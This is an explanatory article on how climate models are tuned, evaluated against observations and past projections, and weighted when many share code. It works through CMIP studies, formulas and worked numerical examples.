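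The climate scientist Steven Sherwood, who refereed the paper, thought its most important information was probably the treatment of aerosols. He observed that most centres that simulate the effect of aerosols on clouds end up adjusting it to something they consider reasonable. The IPCC has used the aerosol forcing in models as evidence about the real forcing, and readers may wrongly assume that this evidence is independent. If modellers keep aerosol cooling below 1.5 W/m² because an IPCC report considers stronger cooling unlikely, their models cannot then be used to support the IPCC's figure.

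### How two errors can fit one record

Past warming is a poor test of sensitivity, because aerosol cooling is so uncertain. While the planet is warming, the ocean takes up heat roughly in proportion to the warming so far, or κT, where κ measures how efficiently the ocean absorbs heat. Putting κT in place of N in the equation N = F + λT gives

T = F / (κ − λ)

As with ECS, different pairs of F and λ can give the same T. For example, two hypothetical models might both have κ = 0.7 and a greenhouse forcing so far of 2.7 W/m².

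| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| λ (W/m² per °C) | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| ECS, for a doubling forcing of 3.9 W/m² | 3.0 °C | 4.9 °C |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −1.0 W/m² | −1.4 W/m² |
| Warming so far | 0.85 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Warming with 6 W/m² of greenhouse forcing and no aerosols | 3.0 °C | 4.0 °C |

No thermometer record could tell the two apart by their total warming so far, but they differ by one degree once governments have cut air pollution and greenhouse gases dominate.

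Jeffrey Kiehl found this pattern in a set of real models in 2007. The more sensitive models had smaller total forcings, so the models' simulations of past warming agreed better than their sensitivities would suggest. Hourdin and colleagues considered this a sign that some groups had tuned to the record, deliberately or not. Later evidence is weaker. Schmidt and colleagues found a correlation between aerosol forcing and sensitivity of only 0.24 in CMIP3 and 0.19 in CMIP5, too low to show that such tuning was general practice. They add that models that reproduce past warming must have smaller forcings if they are more sensitive, whether or not anybody tuned them to match it. An anonymous referee pointed out that a weak correlation doesn't rule out such tuning by some groups.

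GFDL's CM3 model is a clear example of a centre leaving a mismatch with observations uncorrected. The model warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols brightened its clouds too much. After the centre had finalised the model for CMIP5, researchers found that they could get realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size. But this size was smaller than observations support, so tuning to the temperature record would have made the droplets less realistic.

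The timing of past warming can expose some of this compensation. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer model, calibrated to their full model, to estimate past warming if they had kept the sensitivity of 7 °C. The simple model warmed about 0.5 °C more than observed. Strengthening the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² made the overall warming match observations, but left the 1960s to the early 2000s too cold. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so one cannot cancel the other in every decade. Several highly sensitive CMIP6 models are also too cold during this period.

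### Whether tuned-to data can still confirm a model

Modellers who refuse to tune to past warming want to keep it as an independent test. A model adjusted until it matches past warming can no longer fail that test. Tuning also causes a problem when other researchers give more weight to models that match observations. Schmidt and colleagues point out that this weighting favours models tuned to the chosen measure, which need not have better physics or make better predictions. Anyone who tunes a model to past warming and then cites that match as a reason to trust its projections is counting the same evidence twice.

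Other modellers regard the record as too valuable to ignore. The Hamburg team knew that their model would fail, and releasing it unchanged would have given users projections that its developers didn't believe. Independence from the record is also hard to guarantee. Every developer knows how much the world has warmed, and a group can tune to the record by leaving a sensitive parameter alone once the match looks good.

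The two positions are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests, since past warming can legitimately be used once, either to build the model or to test it. A match after tuning is stronger evidence for a model if it was hard to obtain. A model that reproduces rainfall, winds and cloud in dozens of regions after modellers adjust a few parameters has passed a real test, because tuning often fails to produce such a match. Total warming over a century is a single number that modellers can change by adjusting either sensitivity or aerosols, so matching it through tuning is very little evidence for the model.

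Even modellers who tune to the warming record should not fit it too closely. Hourdin and colleagues (2017) estimate that internal variability alone can shift a century's warming by about 0.1 °C either way, so a model tuned more tightly than that is partly fitted to chance.

### Keeping every setting that observations allow

Tuning by hand normally ends with one set of parameter values, although many others might have worked equally well. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) describes this problem, known as equifinality, as fundamental and often overlooked. A method called history matching addresses it by finding settings to reject and keeping the rest.

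Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023), in *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections*, applied it to the French IPSL model. They varied 18 atmospheric parameters and chose 14 targets, 11 for radiation and three for rainfall. They then proceeded in steps:

1. Draw 250 random combinations of parameter values and run the atmosphere model for two years with each.
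2. Use the results to train an emulator for each target, a fast statistical model that predicts the result for untried combinations and estimates its own uncertainty.
3. Score a very large number of new combinations with the emulators, and reject those too far from the observations.
4. Run the real model on a sample of the survivors, retrain the emulators and repeat.

For each target, the score is the gap between prediction and observation, divided by the combined uncertainty:

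score = |prediction − observation| / √(tolerance² + emulator uncertainty²)

The tolerance covers errors in the observations and faults in the model that no setting could fix. For most radiation targets it was 5 W/m². The researchers rejected combinations of settings that scored above 3 on a set number of targets. If the emulator's uncertainty is 3 W/m², a combination that misses a target by 12 W/m² scores 2.1 and is kept, while one that misses by 20 W/m² scores 3.4.

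After three rounds, nine simulations met all the criteria. The researchers picked four with contrasting sensitivities and ran them as full coupled models. Two had noticeable faults, one in its clouds and the other in its Atlantic circulation. The other two, with an ECS of 3.7 and about 5.3 °C, simulated the present climate about as well as the version that IPSL had submitted to CMIP6, which had an ECS of 4.6 °C. If the developers had found either one first, they could have submitted it instead. These versions of one model differ only in their parameters, yet they span about half the range of ECS in CMIP. Since most centres submit only one or two versions, the ensemble probably understates the uncertainty.

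People still use judgement to choose the parameters, ranges, targets and tolerances for automated tuning. The French team, for example, took its energy-balance target from the hand-tuned model because experience had shown that it gave a realistic sea temperature. But people have to write these choices down as numbers, which other groups can inspect. The method can also follow the old order of work. In their draft paper *Linking Atmosphere-Only and Coupled Climate Simulations Through Perturbed Parameter Ensembles*, Ferster, Mignot and colleagues rule out 72% of the possible parameter combinations with single-column tests, and 99% after four rounds of atmosphere runs, before they run the coupled model.

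The method's weak point is its tolerances. If they are too tight, it rejects every setting, and if they are too loose, it keeps settings that compensate for a faulty formula. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, propose dropping any target that the model cannot meet at all. They tested this on 34 parameters of an American atmosphere model that uses machine learning for part of rain formation, and found settings that beat the defaults on several measures. They also warn that a search may find no acceptable setting only because it tried too few. If observations confine each of five parameters to 5% of its range, a million random draws will on average produce less than one acceptable setting. Dropping targets seems sensible as long as modellers publish the list of dropped targets, which shows what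 their model cannot do.

Modelling centres now use machine learning to tune some of the models they submit. Elsaesser, van Lier-Walqui and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to generate a GISS ModelE calibrated physics ensemble (CPE)*, trained a neural network on runs that varied 45 parameters, then used it to find many sets of parameter values that agreed broadly with satellite data. GISS used two of these sets in submissions to CMIP6. The results depended strongly on disagreements between satellite products, so better search methods will not help much where the observations are poor. At a 2026 conference, members of the same team described similar work at modelling centres worldwide (abstract in EGU's *Constraining climate*, 2026).

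### What a useful disclosure contains

CMIP5 did not require centres to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues (2017) suggest that modellers saw tuning as tinkering not worth publishing, and feared that describing it would give arguments to people who dispute climate projections. Judith Curry, a prominent critic of climate models, did recommend their paper in the blog post *The art and science of climate model tuning* (2016) as the one paper on climate modelling to read. But if modellers had kept their tuning secret, users could not have told which of a model's successes were predictions rather than results of tuning.

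Publishing the computer code is not enough, because, as Schmidt and colleagues told their journal's editor, the final code does not show how the modellers arrived at it. Between them, the two 2017 papers ask for:

- the targets at each stage of tuning, and how much weight each received
- the quantities that developers only monitored, stepping in if a value strayed too far
- how they balanced the coupled model's energy, and whether it needed a final adjustment
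- whether past warming, present-day energy imbalance, aerosol forcing or sensitivity influenced any decision
- any parameter that they struggled with or pushed to its limits.

A disclosure should also list the rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them, because discarding a model for its climate sensitivity shapes the ensemble just as adjusting a parameter does. Schmidt and colleagues knew of no model discarded for this reason at the six US centres. Mauritsen and Roeckner disclosed more than most, publishing their notes on the settings and feedback in each experiment. If the tuning is automated, the disclosure should also include the parameter ranges, the tolerances and any targets the modellers dropped.

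Hourdin and colleagues (2017) would also like centres to release two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. Users could then measure how much a projection depends on the developers' tuning choices, which they cannot learn from a written description.

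## Comparing models with what was observed

When a modelling centre discloses how it tuned its model, users can judge which of the model's matches with observations count as evidence for it. The strongest evidence comes from matching observations made after the model was finished. The table lists five kinds of comparison, from least to most independent.

| Comparison | Independence from the model's construction | Main weakness |
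|---|---|---|
| Present-day averages, such as regional rainfall or cloud | Low, because modellers tune to many of them | Reveals little about how the model responds to change |
| Trends since 1850 | Mixed, because some centres tune to global warming, but rarely to regional trends | Internal variability and uncertain aerosol forcing |
| Volcanic eruptions | Fairly high, though developers know what happened | The cooling fades within a few years, too soon to test slow responses |
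| Ancient climates, such as the last ice age | High, because few centres use them in development | Scientists must infer temperatures and forcings from ice, sediment and fossils |
| Forecasts made before the event | Complete | Usually takes decades, and the forecaster may have assumed the wrong emissions |

The most independent test of a model is not always the most informative. For example, if a model disagrees with a reconstruction of the last ice age, the reconstruction may be wrong. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, suggest using records of the past thousand years to check whether a model's slow natural variations are realistic, but warn that regional records are hard to interpret.

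Volcanic eruptions occasionally let scientists check a model's forecast quickly. In January 1992, seven months after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines, James Hansen's group at NASA forecast that the planet would cool by about half a degree, and it then cooled by about that much.

### Fifty years of projections

Forecasts of greenhouse warming take much longer to test, but the first were made more than 50 years ago. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001. Fourteen came from research papers and three from the first three IPCC reports. They compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years was too short a test.

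A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because the modeller assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, the researchers compared warming per unit of forcing as well as warming over time. They called the result the implied TCR:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

The implied transient climate response (TCR) is the warming divided by the change in forcing, multiplied by 3.7 W/m², the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projects 0.9 °C of warming from an extra 1.8 W/m², but the forcing rises by only 1.2 W/m² and the Earth warms by 0.6 °C. The projection is 50% too warm, but the implied TCR is 1.85 °C in both cases, so the error comes from the assumed forcing.

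The researchers counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on temperature over time, while four were too warm and three too cool. Fourteen were consistent on implied transient climate response (TCR).

The best-known projection, published by Hansen's group in 1988, overestimated warming partly because it overestimated forcing. Of its three scenarios, the one the group considered most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because the group expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

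The second method also showed that some projections were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing with no delay from the ocean, so they warmed too much per unit of forcing. They also included only carbon dioxide forcing, which made their total forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The researchers gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. One 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on implied TCR.

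The average score was 0.69 by both methods, so correcting for forcing improved some projections and worsened others. The number of passes rose from 10 to 14 probably in part because the second method adds uncertainty about past forcing, which widens the error margins. The 17 projections are also not fully independent, since five are scenarios from two papers by Hansen's group.

Even so, the projections' record is strong evidence that models can project global temperature. The projections were not systematically too high or too low, and the earliest ones were made when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. RealClimate concluded that current models get things right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for global warming over several decades, but many of the old projections came from very simple models that calculated only global temperature, so their success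 is little help in judging how well a modern model simulates regional rainfall.

### Where the models have gone wrong

"Very few people live in the Arctic, and nobody lives in the global mean," the climatologist Gavin Schmidt says in Quanta Magazine's *How Climate Scientists Saw the Future Before It Arrived* (2025). Regional trends are a harder test, and the models' record on them is mixed.

Simpson and colleagues sorted 27 comparisons between simulated and observed trends into four groups. They counted ten as successes, including the rise in atmospheric moisture and the warming of the Arctic. In seven more, the models got the direction of the trend right, but its size was wrong or doubtful. For example, models underestimate how fast the planet's energy imbalance has grown since 2001. Six were clear discrepancies, and four were uncertain.

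The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific. In most models, greenhouse gases warm the eastern side more than the western side, but since 1979 the west has warmed more. Simpson and colleagues compared this trend with 495 simulations, 271 of them from CMIP6 and the rest from models that research centres had run many times. Only one simulation matched the central estimate from observations, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate. Quanta Magazine reports that this part of the ocean influences droughts from California to Africa, so the error could affect projections for distant regions.

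The Pacific error also complicates the models' success in reproducing global temperature. CMIP6 simulations that warm more in the eastern Pacific also warm more globally. The real world has warmed more than this relationship would predict from the observed Pacific trend. If modellers corrected the Pacific and changed nothing else, their models might warm too little overall.

The surface of the Southern Ocean has cooled slightly since 1979, and its sea ice expanded until a sudden retreat in recent years. Simulations rarely reproduce either trend. Over dry land, models simulate moisture in the air near the ground rising almost as fast as the warming air's capacity to hold it, but observations show no rise on average. The models therefore underestimate how dry the air in these regions has become.

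Models also have biases, which are persistent errors in the average climate they simulate. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a July 2026 literature review by Brown, Bischof and colleagues, finds that each generation of CMIP has reduced many biases but others remain. In the models, the sea surface is too warm in the south-east Pacific, the south-east Atlantic and parts of the Southern Ocean, and too cold in the North Atlantic, the north-west Pacific and the Arabian Sea. Their surface water is generally not salty enough.

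The causes of model biases differ by region. In the eastern tropical oceans, models simulate winds that are too weak, too little vertical mixing and inaccurate clouds. In the North Atlantic, the simulated ocean circulation carries too little heat northwards. Making models more complex can also introduce new biases, for example from the carbon cycle in CMIP7's emissions-driven runs.

### Tracing the cause of a mismatch

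A mismatch between a model and observations doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. Simpson and colleagues list five possible causes: the model's response to forcing, its internal variability, its forcing data, the observations, and the method of comparison.

Internal variability, the chance fluctuations in climate, often causes confusion. The Earth's single history combines these fluctuations with the response to forcing. Averaging many simulations removes most of the fluctuations, so the Earth can differ from the average even if the model is perfect. Researchers should therefore check whether the observed trend lies within the range of individual runs.

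Faulty data can make models and observations disagree, as happened with the coldest winter days. One study reported that the coldest day of the year was getting colder across the northern mid-latitudes, while models simulated warming. But the number of weather stations had fallen in the warmer, southern part of the region, which created a false cooling trend. When researchers later gave the models and the observations the same coverage, the observations showed slight warming, well within the models' range.

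Faulty forcing may also explain why CMIP5 models missed a weakening of summer storm tracks that CMIP6 models reproduce. The CMIP6 models probably do better because they use better data on air pollution, though researchers have shown this rigorously in only one model.

A gap between models and observations can also have several causes at once. Between 1998 and 2012, global warming seemed to pause, while simulated warming continued. Part of the gap arose because the temperature record covered the Arctic poorly, and part because the Earth was being compared with the average of the models. Researchers also examined whether the assumed forcings were wrong. When modellers made tropical Pacific temperatures in a simulation follow observations, the simulation reproduced the slowdown. Much of the remaining gap therefore came from the Pacific, but the experiment did not explain why the Pacific had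 those temperatures.

The Pacific discrepancy remains after most of these checks. It appears in several temperature datasets and does not depend on the start or end year. Its cause is still unclear, but it could come from long-standing model biases in the average state of the tropical Pacific, or from model errors in the Southern Ocean that spread north. Experiments offer some support for both explanations.

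Agreement with observations can also be misleading. In CMIP5, the only simulations that matched the loss of Arctic sea ice were those in which the whole planet warmed too much.

Simpson and colleagues also warn that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes. Some discrepancies will arise by chance. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated trends at the usual 5% level, about five will look like failures even in a perfect model.

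### Shaw and Stevens on accumulating discrepancies

In *The other climate crisis*, Shaw and Stevens (2025) think the regional failures may point to a deeper problem with what they call the standard approach, which applies physical laws at large scales and assumes that large and small scales are well separated. Parameterisations depend on this assumption. The approach correctly predicted that land would warm faster than the ocean and that the Arctic would warm most.

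Shaw and Stevens suspect that the assumption fails for some regional changes. In the tropics, large circulation patterns can grow out of small and medium-sized disturbances, and current models do not simulate this growth. Philosophers of science call a period a "crisis" when accumulating anomalies make scientists lose confidence in their dominant approach, as they did with classical physics before quantum theory.

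The published argument is cautious about whether climate science has reached that point. *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, a summary from Stevens's own Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, accepts that the standard approach may yet explain many of the surprises. It adds that the discrepancies do not weaken the case for cutting emissions, because the prediction of global warming rests on well-understood physics and came true. Stevens told Quanta Magazine more bluntly that the normal way of modelling had "sort of lost its explanatory power".

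Other climate scientists accept many of the discrepancies but do not all agree on the remedy. Stevens favours global models with a grid of about 1 km, which can simulate thunderclouds and ocean eddies directly. Isla Simpson, lead author of the review of trends, told Quanta Magazine that computers are "a long way off" from running such models for long enough and often enough, and that they should not be the only approach. Stevens's group has simulated 90 days per day of computing. At that speed, a single run from 1850 to 2100 would take nearly three years, and the Pacific comparison needed hundreds of runs.

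A finer grid does not guarantee a better model. Isaac Held of Princeton recalled that when earlier modellers refined their grids, the jet stream moved to the wrong place, because errors in the coarser models had been cancelling each other out. But Simpson and colleagues report that higher resolution in one American model reduced the error in ocean temperature trends, for reasons nobody has fully worked out.

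In *Predicting climate change* (March 2026), Shaw presented an AI model that reproduced humidity trends in the US Southwest better than physics-based models did. Researchers are still testing whether it does so for the right reason.

Shaw and Stevens are right that the failures need an explanation, but there are fewer separate problems than failures. Experiments with observed sea surface temperatures suggest that errors in low cloud, radiation and southern storms arise partly because models simulate the wrong pattern of ocean warming. If so, one fault helps explain several failures. It would be serious, but modellers might be able to fix it without abandoning the standard approach.

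### The Rapid Evaluation Framework

In earlier phases of CMIP, each centre evaluated its own model by its own methods, and the results appeared in scattered papers, often too late for the IPCC. The Rapid Evaluation Framework is meant to give everyone the same basic comparisons quickly. Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track*. When a centre publishes new output in the CMIP archive, the software checks the file descriptions, works out which diagnostics the data allow, runs them and posts the results on a public website. A diagnostic compares a model's output with observations or with other models, for example on the seasonal cycle of sea ice.

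The developers combined four existing evaluation packages. They released a version for CMIP6 data in October 2025 and one for CMIP7 in March 2026. The first version covers five or six diagnostics in each of five areas, from the atmosphere to the impacts of climate change, and uses only monthly averages.

Most of the framework's diagnostics ignore uncertainty in the observations, which makes it harder to explain why a model disagrees with them. The developers had planned to measure the spread among runs of the same model, but none of the four packages could do it. A user who sees a model miss an observed trend therefore cannot tell from the framework alone whether internal variability could explain the difference.

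Some diagnostics produce a score between 0 and 1. Hoffman and colleagues say the scores are not meant to separate good models from bad ones, because most models do well in some areas and badly in others. They advise users to look at the underlying maps and choose models for a particular purpose.

Centres can also run the framework privately before they publish, which helps them catch errors but means they could tune their models to its diagnostics. Hoffman and colleagues argue that there are too many diagnostics, and too many inconsistencies between the observations, for anyone to tune a model to all of them. That is a good argument against wholesale gaming, but a centre could still choose the version of its model that scores better on a few prominent measures.

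### Why a good score on the past is not enough

Even a score that nobody tuned for may have little bearing on how well a model projects the future, because most scores measure the average state and projections are mainly about change. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high still measures a rise in temperature correctly. Similarly, a model with a warm bias may project the right amount of warming if the bias stays constant, but the bias may change near a threshold such as the melting point of ice.

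The two retuned versions of the French IPSL model matched the present climate about equally well despite their different climate sensitivities, so comparing them with the present climate could not have shown which version to trust. Past trends are a more relevant test, but uncertainty about the size of aerosol cooling limits what scientists can infer from them about sensitivity.

Researchers can use a score as evidence about the future only if they show that the quantity it measures affects the projected change. For example, the amount of summer sea ice in a model matters for future Arctic warming because a model that starts with less ice can lose less of it. The framework also reports each model's equilibrium climate sensitivity and transient climate response, which are directly relevant to future warming, but there are no direct observations to score them against.

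## Weighting models that share code

A planner with projections from 30 or more models has to combine them. The simplest way is to average them with equal weights, which climate scientists call model democracy. This would be reasonable if the models were independent and equally good, but some match past climate much better than others, and many share code, so the average can count the same mistake several times.

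### Why averages do well

The average of several models usually comes closer to the truth than a typical single model does. For squared errors this always holds, because

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − variance of the models

Suppose three models project 2, 3 and 5 °C of warming for a region, and the true figure is 3 °C. Their squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67. Subtracting the variance of the projections, 1.56, gives the squared error of their average, 0.11. The second model did better, but nobody could have picked it beforehand, and the best model for one region is rarely the best for the next. Over a whole map, the average can therefore have a smaller error than any of the models.

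The gain is large only when the models err in different directions. If the three had projected 4, 5 and 6 °C, their average would have been 2 °C too warm, and averaging would have removed hardly any of the error.

### Two ways to read an ensemble

How much information an extra model adds depends on how the models relate to the real climate. In one interpretation, each model is the truth plus its own error, like one of several measurements of the same table. In the other, the real climate is one more draw from the same population as the models.

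The table gives the typical gap between the average and the truth under each reading, if the models are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Number of models, n | Models scattered around the truth (1/√n) | Truth as one more draw (√(1 + 1/n)) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 °C | 1.12 °C |
| 25 | 0.20 °C | 1.02 °C |
| 100 | 0.10 °C | 1.00 °C |

On the first reading, centres could pin down future warming just by building more models. That is hard to believe, because averaging dozens of models has not removed the biases they share, such as the overly warm sea surface in the south-east Pacific. On the second reading, more models give a better picture of the spread, but the truth may still lie anywhere within it. This reading is safer, but it fails where nearly all the models miss an observed trend, as in the tropical Pacific.

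Shared code makes matters worse under either reading. If the errors of any two models have a correlation ρ, averaging n models is only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 25 models and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number of independent models is about 7, and adding more models of the same kind cannot raise it above 10. *Design of a Regional Climate Model Ensemble* (Evans, Argueso and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that CMIP3's 25 models held as much information as perhaps five to ten independent ones.

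### Families of models

Climate scientists can tell from output alone that models are related. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by the patterns of temperature or rainfall in their control runs. The groups brought together models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmosphere code, and successive versions of one model. In a paper on CMIP5, also called *Climate model genealogy*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that the new models agreed better with observations than older ones did, but that most were strongly tied to their predecessors and some had exchanged code with other models. They wrote that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed".

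A decade later, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of the code itself. They used published descriptions to reconstruct the history of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. They focused on the atmosphere, where clouds cause much of the difference in climate sensitivity between models.

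Accounts of this work differ on the number of families. The researchers' abstract gives 12 main families, as does *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023), a summary from the journal's publisher. A science brief by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service, gives 14. The researchers' figure is more authoritative, but the difference matters little because the few largest families account for most of the effect on the results.

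According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, the three largest families made up 52% of the CMIP5 ensemble and about 70% of CMIP6. This matters because the average ECS also rose between the two phases. When Kuma and colleagues gave less weight to each model in a large family, the CMIP6 average fell by about 0.25 °C, while the CMIP5 average barely changed. The main reason was a group of sensitive models, made up of all six descendants of the atmosphere model from Britain's Hadley Centre and about as many models from a family that began at NCAR in the United States.

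Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, reached a similar result from model output. They compared maps of temperature and air pressure averaged over 101 years and sorted 37 CMIP6 models into 19 groups, counting a model with no close relatives as its own group. The 29 CMIP5 models formed 20 groups, so the larger CMIP6 ensemble did not contain more independent models. They then picked one model at random from each group and repeated the draw 10,000 times. This lowered the median ECS in CMIP6 from 3.87 to 3.44 °C, closing more than 60% of the gap with CMIP5.

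The top of the range, the 95th percentile, stayed at about 5.4 °C because at least two models from outside the families had an ECS above 5 °C. Shared code helps explain why high sensitivities were so common in CMIP6, but centres also arrived at them separately.

Grouping models by shared code does not always give the same families as grouping them by output. Two Japanese models, MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L, share an atmosphere component, yet their climates differ more than those of most unrelated pairs. France's CNRM and IPSL models produce similar output without a common atmosphere code, though the two groups collaborate and their ocean components are similar. Models in the same family do not always have similar climate sensitivity either. The six Hadley models have very similar feedbacks, but the two largest families each span a wide range of ECS, partly because each centre tunes the shared components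 in its own way.

Comparing models' output is the better way to stop near-identical results from counting twice, while comparing their code is better for finding mistakes that several models may have inherited. Grouping models by output requires an arbitrary cut-off for similarity. Merrifield and colleagues chose theirs partly to avoid putting most of CMIP6 in one large family, then checked the groups against published descriptions of the models.

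### A weight for performance and independence

Instead of sorting models into families, researchers can give each one a weight that falls gradually as it becomes less accurate or less distinctive. Sanderson and colleagues (2017) produced weights of this kind for the US Fourth National Climate Assessment. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections*, used the following formula:

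w_i ∝ exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

Here w_i is the weight of model i, and ∝ means that the researcher rescales the weights to add up to one. D_i is the distance between model i and the observations, combined over several measures. S_ij is the distance between model i and another model j, and Σ sums over all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how small a distance has to be to count as close.

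The numerator is larger for models that match the observations better. Brunner and colleagues set σ_D to 0.43. With that value, a model at a distance of 0.43 from the observations scores 0.37, and one twice as far away scores 0.018, about a twentieth as much.

The denominator of each model's weight roughly counts the copies of that model in the ensemble. An exact duplicate adds one to the sum and a distant model adds almost nothing, so two identical models each get half the weight that either would have had alone. If three models perform equally well, and two are near-duplicates while the third is distant from both, the near-duplicates each get about half the weight of the third.

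| Model | ECS | Bottom line | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 °C | about 2 | 25% |
| B, a near-duplicate of A | 5 °C | about 2 | 25% |
| C, independent | 3 °C | about 1 | 50% |

The plain average is 4.3 °C. The weighted average is 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 3, or about 4.0 °C, nearly what the planner would get by deleting one of the duplicates.

This formula may penalize good models for resembling one another when they do so because they all resemble the Earth. Some researchers even give extra weight to models near the ensemble average, because they see agreement as a sign of reliability. Brunner and colleagues reduced the risk by using different measures for D and S. For S they compared average temperature and pressure, including each model's overall bias, which works well as a fingerprint. For D they removed the global bias, because it doesn't correlate with a model's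 future warming, and compared the remaining patterns, the year-to-year variability and the temperature trend.

The trend, which counted for half of D, is the measure most closely related to future warming. But runs of one model can differ in their trends by chance about as much as different models do, so a weight based on the trend alone would partly reflect luck.

### Choosing the two constants

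If σ_D is too small, one or two models receive nearly all the weight and the projection looks more certain than it is. If it is too large, performance hardly affects the weights. Brunner and colleagues chose σ_D by treating each model in turn as if it were reality. They weighted the other models by how closely they matched that model's past, then checked whether its future warming fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted projections. They took the smallest σ_D for which this happened 80% of the time, as it should for a range of that width. This value varied from 0.35 to 0.58 between scenarios and periods, and they used the average, 0.43.

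σ_S works differently, because both extremes lead back to equal weights. If it is tiny, every model counts as independent, and if it is huge, every model counts as a copy of all the others. To find a value in between, the researchers used repeated runs of the same model, which show how far apart true copies can be. This gave 0.54.

They then tested whether the formula detected duplicates. When they entered one run of MIROC6 as if it were a new model, the original's weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. Adding a copy of a German model, MPI-ESM1-2-HR, lowered the original's weight by only about 20%, because the ensemble already included closely related models. Most of the other models that lost weight shared components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, but one had no obvious connection to it.

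### What the weights did to CMIP6

Brunner and colleagues applied the method to 33 CMIP6 models. The best performer, GFDL-ESM4, received about four times its equal share of the weight, and the three worst received less than a twentieth of theirs.

| Projection | Equal weights | Weighted | Change in width of the likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2081–2100, very high emissions | 4.1 °C | 3.7 °C (likely 3.1 to 4.6) | −13% |
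| Warming by 2081–2100, low emissions | 1.1 °C | 1.0 °C (likely 0.7 to 1.4) | −24% |
| TCR | about 2.0 °C (likely 1.6 to 2.5) | 1.9 °C (likely 1.6 to 2.2) | −38% |

The warming figures are relative to 1995–2014. Most of the reduction came from the performance weighting, because several of the models that warm most matched the observations poorly. Every model with a TCR above 2.5 °C received less than an equal share of the weight. The lower end of the projected warming hardly changed.

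To test the whole method, the researchers used 27 older CMIP5 models as stand-ins for reality, since these were not used to set σ_D. For each one, they removed directly related CMIP6 models, calculated the weights from the stand-in's climate between 1980 and 2014, and scored the weighted projections against its later warming. The median score improved by 12 to 22%, depending on the scenario and period. In about 15% of cases the weights made the projection worse, by up to about 25%. The worst case was MIROC-ESM. Weights based on its past climate favoured models with less warming, but it then warmed more than the unweighted average.

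*Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, another CMIP6 study, applied the same kind of test to weights based only on the warming trend and independence, and also reported good results.

These tests are the best evidence for weighting, but they are easier than the real problem. The stand-ins come from the same families of models as those under test, even after the researchers remove the most closely related ones. If all the models omit the same process, the stand-ins omit it too, and the test cannot reveal the error. Brunner and colleagues also found that the largest gains often came from stand-ins far from the ensemble average, which they thought less likely to resemble the Earth. A gain of 12 to 22% is therefore probably nearer the upper end of what users should expect.

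### Equal votes or a smaller set

Defenders of equal weights can point to that 15% risk, and to the weak link between how well a model reproduces the past and how well it projects the future. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, quotes the IPCC's statement that "no universal, robust method for weighting" is available, although the IPCC departed from equal weights for global temperature in the same report.

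Equal weighting gives a centre that submits three versions of its model three times the influence of a centre that submits one, which nobody would choose deliberately. The case for correcting for duplication is stronger than the case for weighting by performance, because two near-identical models clearly provide less information than two different ones, whereas nobody can be sure which errors in simulating past climate matter for projections of the future.

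Many users cannot run their own regional or impact models on an entire ensemble, so they must choose a few members, which amounts to giving the rest a weight of zero. Choosing the best performers may leave them with several relatives of one model. Merrifield and colleagues offer a method that balances three aims by finding the set of models with the lowest cost:

cost = (1 − α − β) × P − α × I − β × S

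P measures how far the chosen models are from observations, I measures how far they are from one another in past climate, and S measures how much their projected changes differ. The user sets α, the weight given to independence, and β, the weight given to spread. The remaining weight goes to performance.

Model independence and a spread of projections are separate aims, because unrelated models can project the same future. For summers in central Europe, AWI-CM-1-1-MR and MIROC-ES2L are fairly independent but project nearly identical changes in temperature and rainfall by mid-century. The projections of two related British models, HadGEM3-GC31-MM and UKESM1-0-LL, are less alike.

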